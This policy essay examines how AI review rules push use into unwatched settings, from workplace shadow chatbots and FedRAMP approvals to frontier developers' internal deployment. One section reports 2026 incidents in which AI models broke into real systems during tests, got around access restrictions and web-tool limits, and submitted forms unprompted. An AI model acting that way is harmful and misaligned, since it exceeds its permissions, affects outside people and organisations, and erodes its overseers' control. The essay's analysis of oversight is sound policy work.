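How much activity moves also depends on how easily people can move it. Offenders tend to stick to places and methods they know, while a company with 20 other plants can shift production to them. Many employees know chatbots from home and can switch to them in seconds, but an organisation that replaces a lending system has to move data, retrain staff and renegotiate contracts. A multinational might still run the system in countries with weaker rules, as a company with several plants shifts production.

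The last condition is that staying in the watched part of the field is expensive. Shadow banks grew most where banks faced the heaviest new burdens, and factories subcontracted more orders when buyers paid them less. With AI, the cost of review per use depends heavily on scale. If a hiring system assesses 100,000 applications after a $50,000 review, the review adds 50 cents to each. The same review for a tool that will help an employee with 50 reports adds $1,000 to each, which gives the employee a strong reason to use the tool without approval.

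Personal chatbot use therefore meets all four conditions, so a larger share of it will probably move than of crime. Large hiring and lending systems meet fewer of the conditions and are more likely to leave review by falling outside the definition of what is covered than by operating in secret. But the conditions only predict how easily a use can move once review begins. Much of the chatbot use at work started before employers had any rules, so it was never under review and did not move to avoid it.

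### Why the figures don't transfer to AI

Researchers could measure displacement in mortgages and pollution because the records covered both watched and unwatched activity. In the United States, both banks and other lenders report most mortgage applications, and large plants report toxic emissions whether or not their county exceeds the air limits. No similar record covers AI use on both company systems and private phones.

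The reasons for moving also differ. A burglar who finds a locked door can give up, but an employee still has to finish the report. That might make the employee more likely to move to AI use that isn't watched, though the employee could also write the report without AI. Nobody can tell from burglary figures which option employees will choose.

The Australian interviews and the survey of Swedish physicians did not measure what share of use moved elsewhere, because neither followed the same uses before and after a rule took effect. The studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban compared behaviour before and after the ban, but they could not count how many people bypassed the block.

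A future study would also have to avoid a problem that Gibson identified in research on air pollution. If a rule pushes activity into the comparison group, the rule looks more effective than it is. Suppose two departments each have 100 risky uses of AI, and one of them introduces review. Its total falls to 80, but ten of the 20 missing uses have moved to the other department, raising its total to 110. A researcher who compares the two totals will conclude that review prevented 30 risky uses, when it prevented only ten.

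## Public release and internal use at AI developers

Outside scrutiny of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, focuses on public release. Before release, a developer may spend months using a model in its own work and tests, a stage called internal deployment. Employees may let the model write code, run experiments or help train its successor. Outsiders learn much less about this stage than about the released product.

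A release is easy to recognise because it has a date and a named product. Journalists and regulators can ask for test results on that day, and customers soon begin to report faults. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a document called a system card with every release. Internal use has no comparable starting point. An engineer might give an unreleased model access to some code on a Monday, and by Friday a colleague might be letting it run experiments overnight. If training is still under way, last week's tests were run on a slightly different model. Often only the company sees the model's mistakes, and it usually decides whether to publish them.

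Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers how the company reviews models before internal deployment and monitors their internal use. The report argues that some kinds of misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through outside use. This is plausible because a model used inside the company may be able to reach its own training code or the tools that monitor it. The comparison does not apply to misuse by criminals, who need a released model or a stolen copy.

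### Where the 2026 incidents happened

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests before deployment, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Their task was to attack a simulated network, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

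Anthropic found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluation group, the company noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, a January break-in involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had held a record of it for about seven months without knowing.

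A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as severe. All four incidents happened in tests, where the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of released products, as is usual when testers want to measure what a model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5, again with the safeguards off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

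Neither the 21% rate (nine in 43) nor the near-zero rate (four in 481 million) describes internal use in general. The institute gave a model an open connection and a hacking task, while most of the 481 million transcripts came from runs in which a model had no such opportunity.

The October disclosure comes closer to everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

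- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool it used for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This covers only one of the two settings in the disclosure, so an agent that an employee uses for ordinary work could still make the same mistake if it has web access.

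OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the incidents OpenAI disclosed in July happened during safety testing, and *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions models that left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Counting the internal incidents among the 19 would require knowing whether a tester, an employee or a customer had given the agent its task in each case.

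In the most prominent case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Here too, it is unclear whether the agent was in internal use, under test or part of a released product. Whichever it was, the three-month delay is evidence of how little an affected government may know.

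All the Anthropic incidents took place in tests or internal use, outside release review. This does not show that release review pushed the risk there, because a developer has to use a model before releasing it and would do so even if no law or policy mentioned releases. Release review probably fails to cover most of this risk rather than displacing it.

Where incidents have been found also depends on where people looked. Anthropic's wide search covered records from its own testing team, evaluations, training environments and agents. A company can search its own test records freely, but it has privacy reasons not to search customers' conversations as freely. Released products may therefore have more unnoticed incidents than the disclosures suggest.

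The cybersecurity tests are a partial exception, because review helped create the risk. Developers and governments run such tests largely to find out whether a model is safe to release, and they remove safeguards to get an accurate answer. Without the tests, those break-ins would not have happened, but customers might have been the first to discover that the model could do such things. The incidents are therefore a better reason to disconnect the test environment than to stop testing.

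### What continued during Anthropic's pause

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that some employees at the two companies now doubt their strongest internal models can ever be released safely. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, summarises the options in the Axios report as keeping future models for internal use only, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or ending the training of stronger models. Only ending training would remove the internal risk from those models.

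On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay describing three restrictions that some news reports conflated. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and limited employees' use of one frontier model while it tested that model further and strengthened its monitoring.

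The pause on release concerned misuse classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Classifiers matter most when strangers can use a model, so it can make sense to keep a model inside the company, where its users are few and known, until the classifiers improve. This does little to stop the model itself from taking actions nobody wanted, which is the danger the summer's tests exposed.

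Much of Anthropic's work continued during the postponement. Models already on sale stayed available, including two released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Because better methods found in December can make the January training run more productive, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the postponement of at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that their model probably underestimates this delay slightly.

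Anthropic also set conditions for internal use. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more capable. The delay is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build ever stronger successors without people keeping up. Gangwar reports that the company will also assess the risks of internal training and has set up highly restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. Johnson reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside the company as evaluators with "employee-like access".

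The waiting period may do more than the postponed training run. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei recommends as law, they estimate delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

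Those larger figures assume that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could improve a model in ten small steps, none of them significant alone, and never have to wait. New York employers could avoid a rule in a similar way, by choosing how much weight to give a hiring score.

All these safeguards are voluntary, and the company can relax them if a competitor pulls ahead. Its critics doubt that they are enough. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The embedded evaluators could make the other promises easier to check,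 because they can see work that the company never describes publicly. However, Anthropic chose to admit them, so they may share some of the reasons Gujarat's old auditors had to be lenient.

A pause on release can reduce total risk while leaving internal risk unchanged. The public is safe from misuse of the new model for longer, and employees use it as they would have anyway. Internal risk would grow only if the pause led to more internal use. Suppose a developer's customers use 60 units of computing power and its staff use 40. If a pause frees ten units and the developer gives them to its researchers, internal use rises by a quarter, and the risk from that increase is displaced. In Anthropic's case, customers kept the older models, so the pause may have freed very little computing power.

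### What the law requires before release

All three sets of rules for frontier models now address internal use. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. In it, they must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they review their safeguards before releasing a model or using one "extensively internally".

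California's SB 53 covers internal use of AI models, but outsiders still see far more when a model is released. A company covered by the law must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The public does not receive these summaries, but the company must publish a report on each new model when it makes the model available to others.

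SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most of the law's definition of these incidents concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a company's database during a test and injured nobody, the incident would probably not qualify, so Anthropic may have had no duty under this law to disclose its summer incidents.

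New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, the state dropped that ban and moved the law much closer to California's, with a published framework at its centre. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state requires anyone outside the company to approve internal use before it begins.

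The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the market. The Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that never placed its strongest model on the market might therefore never have to meet those duties for it.

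The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models goes further by committing companies that sign it to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to protect unreleased models from theft. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The fullest assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office are due around the time the model reaches the market, so release is still the main checkpoint.

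### Duties for the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require checks on internal use as well as public release. Under the first of its five principles, a company would assess the risks every time it began to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would also test the models. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that they could stage simulated cyberattacks to see how well a company protects its models. The government could block both internal deployments and releases.

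Lawmakers could instead base more of the duties on a company's size or its spending on AI research. A company above either threshold would have to secure its systems, monitor its agents and admit inspectors, whatever it planned to release. Amodei's embedded evaluators would fit this approach because they would watch the company's practices continuously.

The case for applying rules to the company is that internal risk depends heavily on things that many models share. One monitoring system may cover hundreds of agents, and one badly configured test environment can expose several models, as it did in the four Anthropic incidents. Company-wide rules also give a developer less reason to keep a model unreleased. It can postpone duties that begin at release by delaying the release, but not duties that already apply to the company.

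People harmed by an AI model can already sue the company responsible, whether or not the model was on sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from such claims, and that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that victims cannot sue if they never learn that an AI agent caused the damage.

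An obvious objection to assessing internal experiments is that it costs money and slows research, and the delay may matter more. Suppose a developer starts 400 internal experiments a year and each needs a three-day assessment. That takes 1,200 working days, or the work of five to six full-time employees, which a company with billions in revenue can easily afford. If ten experiments each depend on the result of the one before, however, the last finishes 30 working days late. Rules can limit the delay by requiring an assessment only for a new model or for extensive use, as SB 53 does, but the company then has to decide what counts as extensive.

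Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a full public account of an unreleased model would reveal to rivals what the company had achieved and might show attackers which weaknesses to look for. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid much of this danger, but the public then has to trust that officials read and understand them. Amodei, quoted by Deutscher, argues for embedded evaluators partly because it is otherwise "difficult for the public to trust what AI companies say about their safety". But evaluators with an employee's access would learn many trade secrets, and each would be another person who could leak or lose confidential material.

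Strict duties could also slow safety research. Researchers who study how a model deceives people need to work with the newest models, sometimes with safeguards removed. If they had to wait 90 days for access, they would find faults later. Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids this by restricting only research that improves future models' capabilities. But the boundary is unclear, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. A company could label such work as safety research and begin without waiting.

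Lifland and colleagues want the government to be able to block dangerous deployments, but they expect its decisions to be disputed because the science of measuring these risks is immature. For slowing development, they prefer a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check than a safety argument but, like the EU's compute threshold, would be a cruder proxy for danger.

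### Whether solving visible problems hastens deployment

A similar argument applies to how companies and governments choose which safety problems to work on. In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, divided safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers can recognise and those that are obscure to them. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while a problem they recognise remains unsolved, but they will not hold it back over an obscure one. Solving a recognised problem can therefore bring deployment forward and leave less time to work on the obscure ones.

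Suppose researchers will solve a recognised problem in year 6 and an obscure one in year 8, and leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as the recognised problem is solved. The system is then in use for two years before the obscure problem is solved. If extra effort solves the recognised problem in year 3, leaders deploy in year 3 and that period grows to five years. If the same effort instead makes leaders understand the obscure problem by year 4, they wait until year 8, when both problems are solved. Dai concludes that making obscure problems recognisable is worth almost as much as solving them.

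Several people replied that leaders do not wait for recognised problems to be solved before deploying AI. The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. If leaders in the example would deploy in year 2 regardless, the conclusion reverses. Solving the recognised problem in year 3 then cuts exposure to it from four years to one, while exposure to the obscure problem stays at six years. Explaining the obscure problem to those leaders would achieve little.

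Anthropic's pause is some evidence for each side. The company held back releases because of a recognised fault in its classifiers, which fits Dai's premise. Fixing the classifiers would remove that obstacle even if less visible problems remained. But the pause on release did not stop internal research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing or limiting some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping. Recognised problems may delay a release by weeks or months but delay internal use much less.

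Another reply, which Dai associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers may need to solve the visible problems first. Learning to make today's models follow human intentions may teach researchers what they need to know to control far more capable ones. Dai asks in response whether there are still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. The disagreement is partly about how much of the knowledge carries over, which varies by problem.

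Dai's argument is about problems, while the rest of the evidence on review is about deployments. A deployment can be illegible even when everyone understands its main problem, as with a chatbot on a doctor's phone that gives wrong answers. Dai's argument also has no data behind it. Testing it would require knowing when companies would have deployed their systems if a particular problem had stayed unsolved.

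One critic thought the greater danger was that a visible fix could make a hidden problem worse. The critic's example was a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. This visibly reduces rude and dangerous replies, but it may also teach the model to hide faults that the raters would dislike. Those faults would then be harder to find, even if no leader deployed anything sooner.

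## Lowering the reasons to avoid review

People avoid review when it is more trouble than the penalty they expect for skipping it. Heavier penalties encourage hiding, so an organisation may do better to make review easier or the approved route more useful. It can decide simple cases quickly, supply its own good AI tool, let people start under supervision, or stop treating candid applications worse than vague ones. Each change can reveal hidden uses, but can also let through something a stricter reviewer would have stopped.

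### Quick decisions for low-risk uses

FedRAMP, a US federal programme, checks the security of cloud services, which are software and storage that agencies use over the internet. When the White House told it to modernise in July 2024, approval took more than a year on average. The programme then cut paperwork and automated some of the checks. By August 2025 approval took about five weeks, according to the General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP (GSA, 2025). Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) describes this figure as the agency's own estimate.

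The programme approved 144 services in the year to September 2025 and cleared its backlog, according to FedRAMP's timeline. By late July, with two months of the budget year left, it had received 69 applications through its older route, more than the previous full-year record of 67 (FedRAMP, 2025). This fits the idea that people are more willing to enter a quicker review, but the increase is small, and growing demand for cloud software could explain it. None of these figures counts the unapproved services that agencies were using, so we can't tell from them whether displacement fell.

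The extra speed may also have reduced scrutiny. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, and people who have worked there told the news organisation ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that reforms had strengthened oversight. In two pilots of the new process, FedRAMP initially approved 12 of 26 submissions in one and 8 of 14 in the other, with more approvals to follow, so it was not accepting everything it received. In August 2025, GSA gave AI services priority in the faster process (GSA, 2025).

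A quicker review can be somewhat less thorough and still prevent as much harm if fewer people avoid it. Suppose 100 uses would each cause 10 units of harm without review. A slow review cuts the harm to 4 units per use, but people avoid it for 40 of the uses, so the total is 640. If a quicker review covers 90 uses, the total is the same when each reviewed use causes 6 units of harm. The quicker review can therefore prevent a third less harm per reviewed use without increasing the total. This assumes that it doesn't lead people to start uses they wouldn't have started under the slow one.

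A separate route for simple cases is not always faster. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* reports that before the pandemic, the committee's expedited reviews took a median of 15.5 working days, while its regular reviews took 9.5. During the pandemic, expedited reviews were faster, at 9.5 days compared with 11 for regular ones.

A time limit can prevent this, but if it ends in automatic approval, an overloaded committee will approve its hardest cases without examining them. Automatic refusal would not help the applicant. An organisation could instead send overdue applications to a named manager who must decide.

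A standing approval removes the wait by covering a whole category of use in advance. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, sorts AI uses into three zones. Drafting letters or rewriting instructions in plain language is green and needs only ordinary professional checks. Risk alerts are yellow and need local testing, human review and a way to report errors. Autonomous prescribing is red, and the guide tells clinicians to avoid it unless formal evidence and governance are in place.

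The weak point is that users have to decide which zone their own uses belong in. The guide puts a doctor's private brainstorming about possible diagnoses in the green zone and diagnostic suggestions in the yellow one. A doctor who asks a chatbot what might be wrong with a patient could honestly choose either. A hospital could check a sample of green uses each month, which would take far less work than reviewing every one in advance, and move the boundary if it finds doctors are relying on the answers.

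### Supplying a tool that people want to use

People who can open an approved tool straight away don't have to wait for review. But if the tool works less well than a free chatbot, they have another reason not to follow the rules.

The security company Netskope found that the share of workplace AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% as the share with an account managed by their organisation rose from 25% to 62%. The figures come from monitoring data, collected between October 2024 and October 2025 according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026), so they don't depend on employees admitting to using personal apps.

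This large fall in share came while the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. An organisation that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal apps, would now have 300, with 141 on personal apps. The number of people using personal apps would have nearly doubled, even though their share fell from 78% to 47%. The supplied accounts may have prevented a larger rise, or they may have gone mainly to people who had never used AI at work.

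The share of users who switch between personal and managed accounts also rose, from 4% to 9%. Netskope, which sells software that monitors and blocks AI tools, takes this as a sign that the approved tools still lack features or convenience. Its data may miss use on private phones.

Entertainment companies have faced a similar choice, since viewers who can't get a programme legally may copy it illegally. MESA's conference slides *HITS Keynote STREAMING SHARING STEALING* (2016) report that piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11% after the network removed them from iTunes in 2007, and that piracy of ABC's fell by 18% after it added them to the streaming service Hulu in 2009. They also report a 6.5% fall after a film studio put older films on iTunes. Legal supply therefore drew some people away from piracy, though most piracy continued.

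An experiment found an even smaller effect. Researchers gave some households a free package of premium television and compared them with others that did not get it. The gift did not change how likely a household was to use BitTorrent, a common tool for sharing pirated files, according to International Business Times' *Can Netflix stop piracy?*. Downloads fell by 4.2% on average. They fell by 18% in a small group of households, perhaps because the package happened to include what those households wanted. An AI tool that suits most staff may likewise do little for those whose work it doesn't fit.

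It can be hard to get staff to use an approved tool. In late 2023, Boston Children's Hospital launched a chatbot that meets American health privacy law and publicised it with an education campaign. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* (Rader, Rai and colleagues, 2026) covers its first 14 months. Of about 15,800 employees, 2,149 asked for access. A third of those never logged in, and others logged in but never typed a question, so about 7% of all employees used the chatbot.

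The approved chatbot had several disadvantages. Staff had to fill in a form saying why they wanted it, new models arrived months after their public release, and the chatbot couldn't search the internet. It also had a monthly limit on text. Only about 59 people reached the limit, and the hospital raised it for those who did so regularly, but some users said they felt "stressed" or "worried" about running out. When Rader and colleagues asked people why they had not used the tool or had stopped using it, half of the 142 who replied said they had not had time to explore it. About a fifth said they couldn't work out how to use it, and only 6% said they needed other features.

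Those answers suggest that training and easy access matter more than the newest model. But only about one in ten of the people surveyed replied, and several of them said they already had another AI platform. The researchers did not measure use of consumer chatbots, so nobody can tell from this study whether the approved tool replaced any of it.

A tool inside software that staff already have open may do better. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes an assistant that a hospital built into its patient records. Over five months 1,028 people used it, and 55% of them were active at least once a week. These figures, too, measure approved use, not how much unapproved use the assistant replaced. Hospitals that run their own models also struggle to keep up with commercial ones. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, from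 a German university hospital, concludes that a single hospital can't compete with the computing infrastructure of a company like OpenAI.

### Provisional approval and sandboxes

Some uses are hard to assess before anyone has tried them. Provisional approval lets such a use start on a small scale while a reviewer watches, as in the staged checks of Utah's prescribing pilot. Because the applicant doesn't have to prove everything in advance, review becomes easier to enter, especially for the uses that would otherwise be most likely to avoid it.

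In a regulatory sandbox, a company and a regulator agree on a plan, and the company then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time, sometimes under real conditions. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, a company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, although it still has to pay for any damage it causes. The company therefore has less to fear from showing the regulator an unfinished system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the company can get an exit report at the end, which the public can see only if both the company and the regulator agree.

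Every EU country originally had to have an AI sandbox running by August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and lets the EU's AI Office open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running and 16 countries had not announced their plans, according to a count cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to write guidelines for other companies.

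Financial regulators have used sandboxes for longer, starting in Britain in 2016. Marcelin reports that studies suggest these sandboxes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in financial technology companies. Those are benefits to the companies, and they don't show that customers were safer or that the sandboxes attracted businesses that would otherwise have avoided regulation. Investors may also have favoured the companies in a sandbox because regulators had picked promising ones.

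Sandboxes have other limits. Marcelin warns that companies may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox, and cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. A sandbox that takes a dozen systems at a time can reach only a small part of a market. A doctor using a chatbot on a phone has no product to submit, so a sandbox is of little help there.

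A more serious danger is that provisional use becomes permanent before anyone has finished the review. ProPublica reconstructed such a case from internal FedRAMP records and interviews. Federal rules let agencies use a cloud service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. In early 2020 the Justice Department adopted GCC High, a Microsoft package of email and office software for sensitive government data. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. After more than three years, 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they still didn't have what they needed even for the email service, and they ended the review.

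FedRAMP started again in 2024 with a new team, which managed to examine two of the package's many services. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". By then other agencies and military contractors depended on the product, and rejecting it would have disrupted their work. FedRAMP approved it that December, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks.

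Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions. Its main contact with FedRAMP said there was no standard for the diagrams. The Chinese hackers who stole officials' emails in 2023 had broken into a cheaper Microsoft product, not GCC High. The case is evidence that reviewers can lose the practical ability to refuse, but it doesn't show that a refusal would have prevented an attack.

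Drug regulators have had the same difficulty. In 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that a later trial confirmed its benefit. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the approval lasted until 2023. Regulators can reduce this danger by limiting the number of users, letting approval expire unless the evidence arrives, and requiring a plan for removing the product before anyone depends on it.

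### Giving credit for stated uncertainty

An honest applicant can do worse than a vague one because it gives reviewers more to object to. FedRAMP's reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the kind of diagram they wanted from Microsoft. One reviewer told the Justice Department that whenever the team had seen inside one of Microsoft's "black boxes", it had found a problem. A company in that position may expect more trouble from a detailed answer than from an incomplete one.

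A committee can remove some of this advantage by changing how it scores applications. Suppose it wants evidence about ten hazards, and two teams have each dealt with five. One team lists the remaining five as open questions, with a plan to investigate each, while the other leaves them out. If reviewers deduct a point for each weakness they read about, the first team loses five points and the second loses none. If they instead deduct one point for a stated gap with a plan to investigate it, and three for an omitted hazard, the first team still loses five points but the second loses 15.

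Applicants could exploit this by listing every uncertainty they can think of. A committee can guard against that by giving credit only for uncertainties that lead applicants to change the plan, for instance by narrowing the use, scheduling a test or naming a result that would end the trial. The scoring also works only for hazards on the committee's list. A team that knows about an unlisted hazard can still gain by keeping quiet, unless it faces a heavier penalty if the committee later learns that it knew.

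Conditional drug approval in the European Union is a useful precedent. The regulator can approve a medicine for an unmet need on incomplete data if it judges that the likely benefit outweighs the risk of acting before all the data are in. The company must then finish studies that fill the gaps by set dates, and the approval lasts one year at a time. A company can therefore disclose a gap without being automatically refused.

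Assessors also need to be able to admit what they don't know. In 2020, Coalfire and Kratos, which Microsoft had hired to assess GCC High, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former reviewer who spoke to ProPublica. Kratos stands by its official assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise such concerns in confidence because their clients were paying for the official reports. An agency that read only the official report would not have known about the private warnings. GSA says that assessors should record such problems as formal findings.

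### Speed and trust

In an October 2026 commentary, Rader and Brownstein argue that faster approval won't be enough unless hospitals also invest in trust through open rules, proper validation, and the involvement of clinicians and patients. They combine approval speed and trust into four situations.

| Hospital's response | Little investment in trust | High investment in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Staff use unapproved tools, and nobody monitors the risk | The process is open and well meant, but staff still work around it |
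| Fast | Useful tools arrive quickly, but may provoke a backlash | Staff have approved tools that meet their needs, and unapproved ones lose their appeal |

Their example of a backlash is the Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies to the English health service. NHS England says the platform has helped treat about 110,000 more patients in operating theatres and cut discharge delays by 15%. But around 60,000 patients withdrew their records over about four months in mid-2026. In July a parliamentary committee recommended that the government prepare to drop the platform in February 2027, when the contract allows it.

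The example is weaker evidence about speed than about trust. A minister linked the withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir's role, and patients who object to the company might object just as much after a slow approval. The platform was also an official system from the start, so it can't show whether quick approval reduces hidden use.

The table is a framework that Rader and Brownstein did not test. One test would be to compare hidden AI use in hospitals that only sped up approval with hidden use in hospitals that also became more open. Staff may well lack trust too. In *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026), two thirds of the 335 health professionals surveyed had no confidence in existing oversight of AI. However, fewer than 2% of those invited took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

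Experience at Boston Children's, where Rader and Brownstein both work, suggests that speed and trust may not be enough. The hospital offered an approved tool early and supported it with governance and education, but most employees never asked for access. Staff also need time to learn a tool and a reason to prefer it.

### Rewarding those who went ahead

The strongest argument against making approval easier is that it can let in dangerous uses and reward people for ignoring the rules. GCC High is a warning about both risks, even though the rules allowed agencies to adopt it early. Reviewers approved it partly because it was already widely used, after the evidence alone had failed to convince them. A supplier that saw this could reasonably decide to win customers first and produce the documents later. Competitors that had already done the paperwork would have gained little from it.

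The same can happen inside a hospital. If managers approve a chatbot because half the doctors already use it, they are relying on its popularity, which doesn't show that it is safe. Doctors who waited for permission may conclude that they wasted their time, and fewer will wait for the next tool. An amnesty for people who disclose past use carries a similar risk.

A reviewer can limit this by first judging the evidence as if nobody had started using the product. The disruption a refusal would cause then affects only how quickly people have to stop using it. The GCC High decision would still have been hard, because Justice Department officials considered the cloud safer than the government's old data centres, and a hasty return to those could have created risks. But FedRAMP could in principle have refused approval and given agencies two years to leave. Users who went ahead without permission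 should also get no priority over those who applied.

### When a ban is still right

A ban reduces harm compared with having no rule, unless hidden uses are both numerous and more dangerous. It may still do less good than supervised approval, but that is a separate comparison to make.

Suppose 100 people want to use a tool that causes 4 units of harm per user under supervision and 16 in secret. Supervised approval causes 400 units of harm if everyone accepts it. A ban causes less only if fewer than 25 people use the tool in secret. If supervision works poorly and each approved user causes 12 units, the ban causes less harm as long as fewer than 75 do. Easier approval may also attract new users. With another 100 users at 4 units each, approval causes 800 units, and the ban causes less harm if fewer than 50 people use the tool in secret. These totals leave out the tool's benefits, which favor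 approval when they are large.

A ban on an AI tool removes the approved way to use it, so people weigh the tool's whole benefit against the penalty they expect. Those who keep using it are likely to be the people who gain the most from it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can make up for slow or inaccessible software. Some of the eight whose companies prohibited AI admitted using it secretly, and three interviewees described using it on a personal laptop instead of a company device. One had to choose between hiding it to keep the job and "being slower". The group is small and has unusual needs, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often bans fail for other workers.

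An employer can make exceptions for people with a strong need, but it has to explain them. The acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency used ChatGPT in 2025 under a temporary exception to the agency's block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). The exception may have been justified, but staff who see their leaders using a forbidden tool may doubt that it is dangerous. A disabled programmer also has at least as good a claim to an exception.

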